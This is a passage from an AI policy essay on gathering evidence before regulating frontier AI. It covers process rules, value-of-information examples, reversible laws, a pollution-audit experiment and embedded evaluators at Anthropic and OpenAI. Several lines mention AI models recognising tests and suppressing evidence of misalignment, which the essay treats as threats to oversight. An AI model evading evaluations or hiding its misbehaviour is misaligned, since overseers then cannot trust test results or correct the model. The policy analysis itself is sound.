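Supporters can answer that American companies lead the field and that their rivals learn from them, so stopping the leaders would slow everyone down. Trump claims that the United States is ahead of China "by a lot". If so, it could pause for a while without being overtaken, and could use the time to negotiate. How long it could pause depends on the size of the lead and on how much foreign developers rely on American work, both of which researchers can study. A lead of six months might be enough for a short pause, but it would do little to make a permanent ban work unless other countries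 joined.

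## Policies that produce evidence

A government that lacks evidence can pass rules that make it easier to find, as Casper and colleagues recommend for AI. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their AI systems, from process regulation, which limits how developers go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet is a process rule.

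They accept that poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, though not always a decisive one, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner. If a government bans a harmless food ingredient, people lose something they liked, and nobody may ever discover the mistake because nobody eats the ingredient any more. If it requires a pointless label, companies waste a little money on printing, but researchers still get data on what is in the food.

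### Fifteen objectives

Casper and colleagues list 15 goals for governments that want more evidence, and none of the goals depends on which AI risk turns out to matter most.

| Type | Objectives |
|---|---|
| Institutions | Set up a national institute to study risks and evaluate systems |
| Documentation | Make developers register frontier models and document nine things in all: the registration itself, intended uses and scale, internal risk assessments, independent risk assessments, plans to reduce risks, monitoring after release, security, computing resources, and shutdown procedures |
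| Accountability | Give authorities the full documents and the public a redacted version; let courts compare a developer's documents with those of its peers |
| Other practices | Label AI-generated content, protect whistleblowers, and require incident reports |

By their count, the EU had fully met nine of these and partly met five as of February 2025. The United States and the United Kingdom had each fully met one, by having an institute. California has since adopted several through SB 53.

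Companies now have a reason not to write dangers down. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning that an engineer's email about a design fault may later help somebody sue the company. If every developer had to keep records of dangers and courts could compare them, careless developers would stand out. Much of Casper and colleagues' argument depends on such comparisons, but none of the seven jurisdictions they examined allows them. Comparing records might work, but with only about a dozen leading developers, their lawyers could also settle on the same safe wording so that no developer stood out.

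### Do process rules really cost little?

One objection is that 15 sets of duties are a burden. Casper and colleagues reply that process rules are generally much lighter than substantive ones, and that the largest developers have already promised to do the hardest parts, such as risk assessments. This reply is only partly convincing, because a legal duty burdens a company more than a promise it can drop.

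Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's study of how far AI is speeding up research at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks. If a dozen developers each had four assessments of that size every year, the work would take about 25 full-time assessors. Their cost would be trivial compared with the cost of training the models. But skilled assessors are scarce, and a rule that made every release wait for one could cause delays so long that it would no longer be just a process rule.

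Companies also fear that the information they hand over will be used to justify stricter rules. Casper and colleagues answer that stricter rules would follow only if the evidence persuaded policymakers, and that a democracy shouldn't be protected from information. This is right if the information gives a fair picture. But incident reports record harms and not benefits, and a legislature could mistake better reporting for growing danger and pass a bad law.

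They have no reply to the objection that worries me-too regulators least and should worry them most, which is false reassurance.

A regulator that copies another country's disclosure law may treat a large number of disclosures as proof of safety. In February 2026, Anthropic published a risk report concluding that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed that part of the report and found that the evidence in it did not support the conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey, and its summary had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based that judgment on other evidence, including its own tests. A government that required only internal assessments would have received a correct conclusion with no way to tell that the evidence for it was poor.

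Process rules have little downside if they come with outside checks and do not replace something better. A legislator who drops a useful safeguard because the paperwork looks impressive gives up a lot in exchange.

### What information is worth

The value of information is the expected gain from learning something before making a decision:

value of information = expected value of choosing after learning − expected value of the best choice now

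Take the invented choice between no rule, a reporting duty and licensing, with probabilities of 0.90 that the risk is mild, 0.05 that it is severe and licensing works, and 0.05 that it is severe and licensing fails. The best choice now is the reporting duty, worth −9.8. If the government could learn the true state first, it would choose no rule (0), licensing (−30) or reporting (−90) to match:

0.90 × 0 + 0.05 × (−30) + 0.05 × (−90) = −6.0

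Perfect information is therefore worth 3.8 points, and the government should not give up more than that to get it.

Real studies answer narrower questions. The table shows the value of each answer, assuming licensing has a 50% chance of working whether or not the risk is severe.

| What the government learns | If a severe risk has a 10% chance | If it has a 60% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the risk is severe | 2.3 | 3.8 |
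| Whether licensing would work | 0.4 | 8.4 |
| Both | 3.8 | 12.8 |

A government that thinks the danger is probably small gains most from research on the danger, but one that already thinks the danger is likely gains more from finding out whether its remedy works. AI policy mostly lacks this second kind of evidence.

Information helps with a decision only if it could change the choice. In this example, the reporting duty is the best option whenever the chance of a severe risk is between about 9 and 78 percent. Even an excellent study that moved the estimate from 15 to 40 percent would therefore not help with this decision, though it might help with another.

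Information that people can game may be worse than no information. Suppose a test raises the alarm for 80 percent of severe risks and 20 percent of mild ones. If the government keeps the reporting duty after an alarm and drops it after a clean result, the test is worth about 1 point. Now suppose models learn to recognise the test, so that it catches only 20 percent of severe risks. An alarm is then equally likely for severe and mild risks, so the test is uninformative. A government that knew this would ignore the test, but one that still trusted it would drop the reporting duty too often and end up at −10.0, slightly worse than if it had never run the test.

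### Keeping the choice open

Information is also less useful when it arrives late. Suppose the costs and harms in the example fall evenly over ten years, and the government starts with the reporting duty. If it learns the true state after one year and can change course, its expected result improves by 3.4 points, from −9.8 to −6.4. If it learns after five years, the gain is only 1.9 points. If it can't change course, it gains nothing by learning the true state at any point.

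Option value is economists' term for the benefit of being able to change course later. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that it counts against developing wild land, because nobody can undo the development if people later discover that they value the land more as it was. In AI, releasing a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) is hard to undo, since anyone can keep a copy. A law can also be hard to undo once companies have organised themselves around it and an agency depends on it for its budget. Option value therefore favours reversible steps, whether towards regulation or away from it.

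The arithmetic depends on harm building up gradually. If most of it could come from one disaster in the first year, learning the truth in the second year would be of little use.

David Collingridge described a related problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee its harms. By the time the harms are obvious, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. In one of Collingridge's examples, an early British royal commission on the motor car thought the most serious problem was dust from untarred roads.

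Collingridge's dilemma makes the evidence dilemma worse, because AI gets harder to control while policymakers wait for evidence. This problem is easy to overstate, since governments did eventually get seat belts into cars and lead out of petrol. Collingridge advised favoring technologies and decisions that people can easily correct when they turn out to be wrong, rather than relying on better forecasts. For AI policy, this means that a law should be designed so that people can easily tell if it isn't working.

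### Building a law that can be evaluated

Legislators can do several things to make a law's effect measurable, and most have to happen before it starts.

Policymakers can choose the outcome measure before a policy takes effect. A hiring-software law might specify the share of applicants from each group who get an interview, and require that figure to be collected for a year before any audits begin. New York City did not do this for Local Law 144, which is one reason nobody knows whether the law reduced discrimination.

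Lawmakers can introduce a law in stages. If a city randomly assigns 300 employers to three yearly waves, the employers still waiting are a fair comparison group for those already covered. This is easier to defend politically than a permanent control group because the law eventually covers every employer. A phased rollout would not work for a dozen frontier developers that sell the same models everywhere.

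Sandboxes let companies try products under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with relaxed rules. They can reveal problems early, but companies apply to join, so the entrants are not typical. People also tend to measure what is easy to measure. Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues found in *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* that companies entering Britain's financial sandbox went on to raise about 15 percent more capital, which doesn't show whether their customers were any safer. A regulator with more applicants than places could choose by lottery and also track the applicants it turned away.

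A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it, and a review clause requires an evaluation by a set date. A sunset clause alone guarantees a vote but doesn't guarantee evidence on whether the law works. For instance, the US Congress repeatedly extended expiring surveillance powers in the Patriot Act. A sunset clause works better with a review that is due well before the vote and uses data the law has required companies to supply from the start.

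### An audit rule that got a clear answer

The Indian state of Gujarat requires many factories to have their pollution audited. Until recently, each factory chose and paid its own auditor, which gave auditors a reason to report low pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to test a remedy, as reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

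Researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a new auditing system for two years, while the rest kept the old one. Under the new system, the regulator's side picked each auditor at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technicians repeated some of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more for being accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the particulate limit, while the repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did. Auditors in the new system were 80 percent less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant. Pollution from the factories they audited also fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other factories. This modest drop came mostly from the worst polluters. The regulator later adopted random assignment of auditors.

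The experiment answered the questions about compliance, behaviour and harm together because someone other than the auditor measured the chimney emissions. It changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. It also doesn't show that AI audits would work, since there is no agreed way to independently check an auditor's measurement of how dangerous a model is. But New York's employers also hire their own auditors, and the city could assign auditors at random to half of those employers next year.

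### What current AI measures could show

The main measures now in use or under discussion for frontier AI have no comparison groups, so they are unlikely to show how much harm they prevent, though they can still provide evidence on other questions.

| Measure | Who sees the data | Who may withhold it | What it could settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | The EU's AI Office; the public sees summaries at most | Developers may cut sensitive material from public versions | Whether developers comply |
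| METR at Anthropic | METR's embedded staff | Anthropic, through redactions | Whether the company's safety claims hold up |
| OpenAI's assessors | Four outside organisations, each within a set scope | OpenAI, through access limits and redactions | Whether particular tests and safeguards work as claimed |
| Published incident reports | Everyone | The developer, which decides what to publish | Whether a kind of failure can happen |
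| Amodei's proposed wait | Whoever the law gives access | Depends on the law | Whether testers find a serious danger in time |

**The EU code.** Developers can sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models send the AI Office their safety frameworks and a report on each model. This lets the office, but not outside researchers, check whether companies did what they promised and compare reports from year to year. Meta, which declined to sign, is a poor control group because it is only one company, it chose to stay out, and the Act still applies to it. The code would yield much better evidence if the office asked every signatory for the same few figures, such as how often a standard set of attacks gets past a model's safeguards, and published the totals.

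**Evaluators inside Anthropic.** Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the six evaluators can publish without the company's approval. Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). This is an improvement on an earlier review, when Anthropic could veto publication altogether, though *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic made no redactions.

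METR's study of research at Anthropic shows what such access can produce. The evaluators held about fifteen interviews, examined internal data, and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny reports that they would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic made redactions, but METR had the right to say whether its findings depended on the redacted material, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust.

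**Evaluators inside OpenAI.** In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators similar access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, describes narrower arrangements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on the company's alignment tests and says the access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff, may request redactions, and bars Transluce from publishing results on models used only within OpenAI. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full report.

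The restriction on internal models matters because the danger may appear before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying training and internal use as well. But in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the groups.

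Embedded evaluators could provide good evidence about company behaviour if they kept the right records. Constantin (2026), *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is reasonable, but if the company fixes a fault quietly and the published report omits it, nobody outside learns that the evaluators prompted the fix. A dated log of each finding and the company's response would be close to conclusive evidence that they did. Transluce has taken a step in this direction by promising to publish which access requests OpenAI declined.

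**Published incident reports.** One honest report can prove that a kind of failure is possible, as the Hugging Face case did. Reports can't show whether failures are becoming more common unless developers also publish how much their agents are used. If incidents double while agents work four times as many hours, the hourly rate has halved. Even a falling rate could mislead, since a model trained not to get caught would produce fewer reports. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* advises analysts to ask whether training may be suppressing evidence of worse misalignment.

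Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. This is a substantive rule because it limits what a company may do with its model, but its main purpose is to allow time to gather evidence. It also leaves the developer free to decide against using the model.

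The wait looks barely long enough. METR's study at Anthropic took 85 days, from the start of work on August 12 to publication on November 5, and covered only one of the three questions METR recommends asking. The others are whether models are aligned and whether they could get away with serious harm. Separate teams would have to work on all three at once, with access from the first day. Meanwhile, at METR's estimated pace, the tasks that a rival's models can complete would grow about 50 to 75 percent longer, so a wait that binds only some developers would let the others gain ground.

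Legislators could learn how long the waiting period should be by requiring evaluators to record the date of every serious finding. If evaluators were still making serious findings in the last weeks, the period would be too short. If they made nearly all of them in the first month, developers could reasonably ask for a shorter one.
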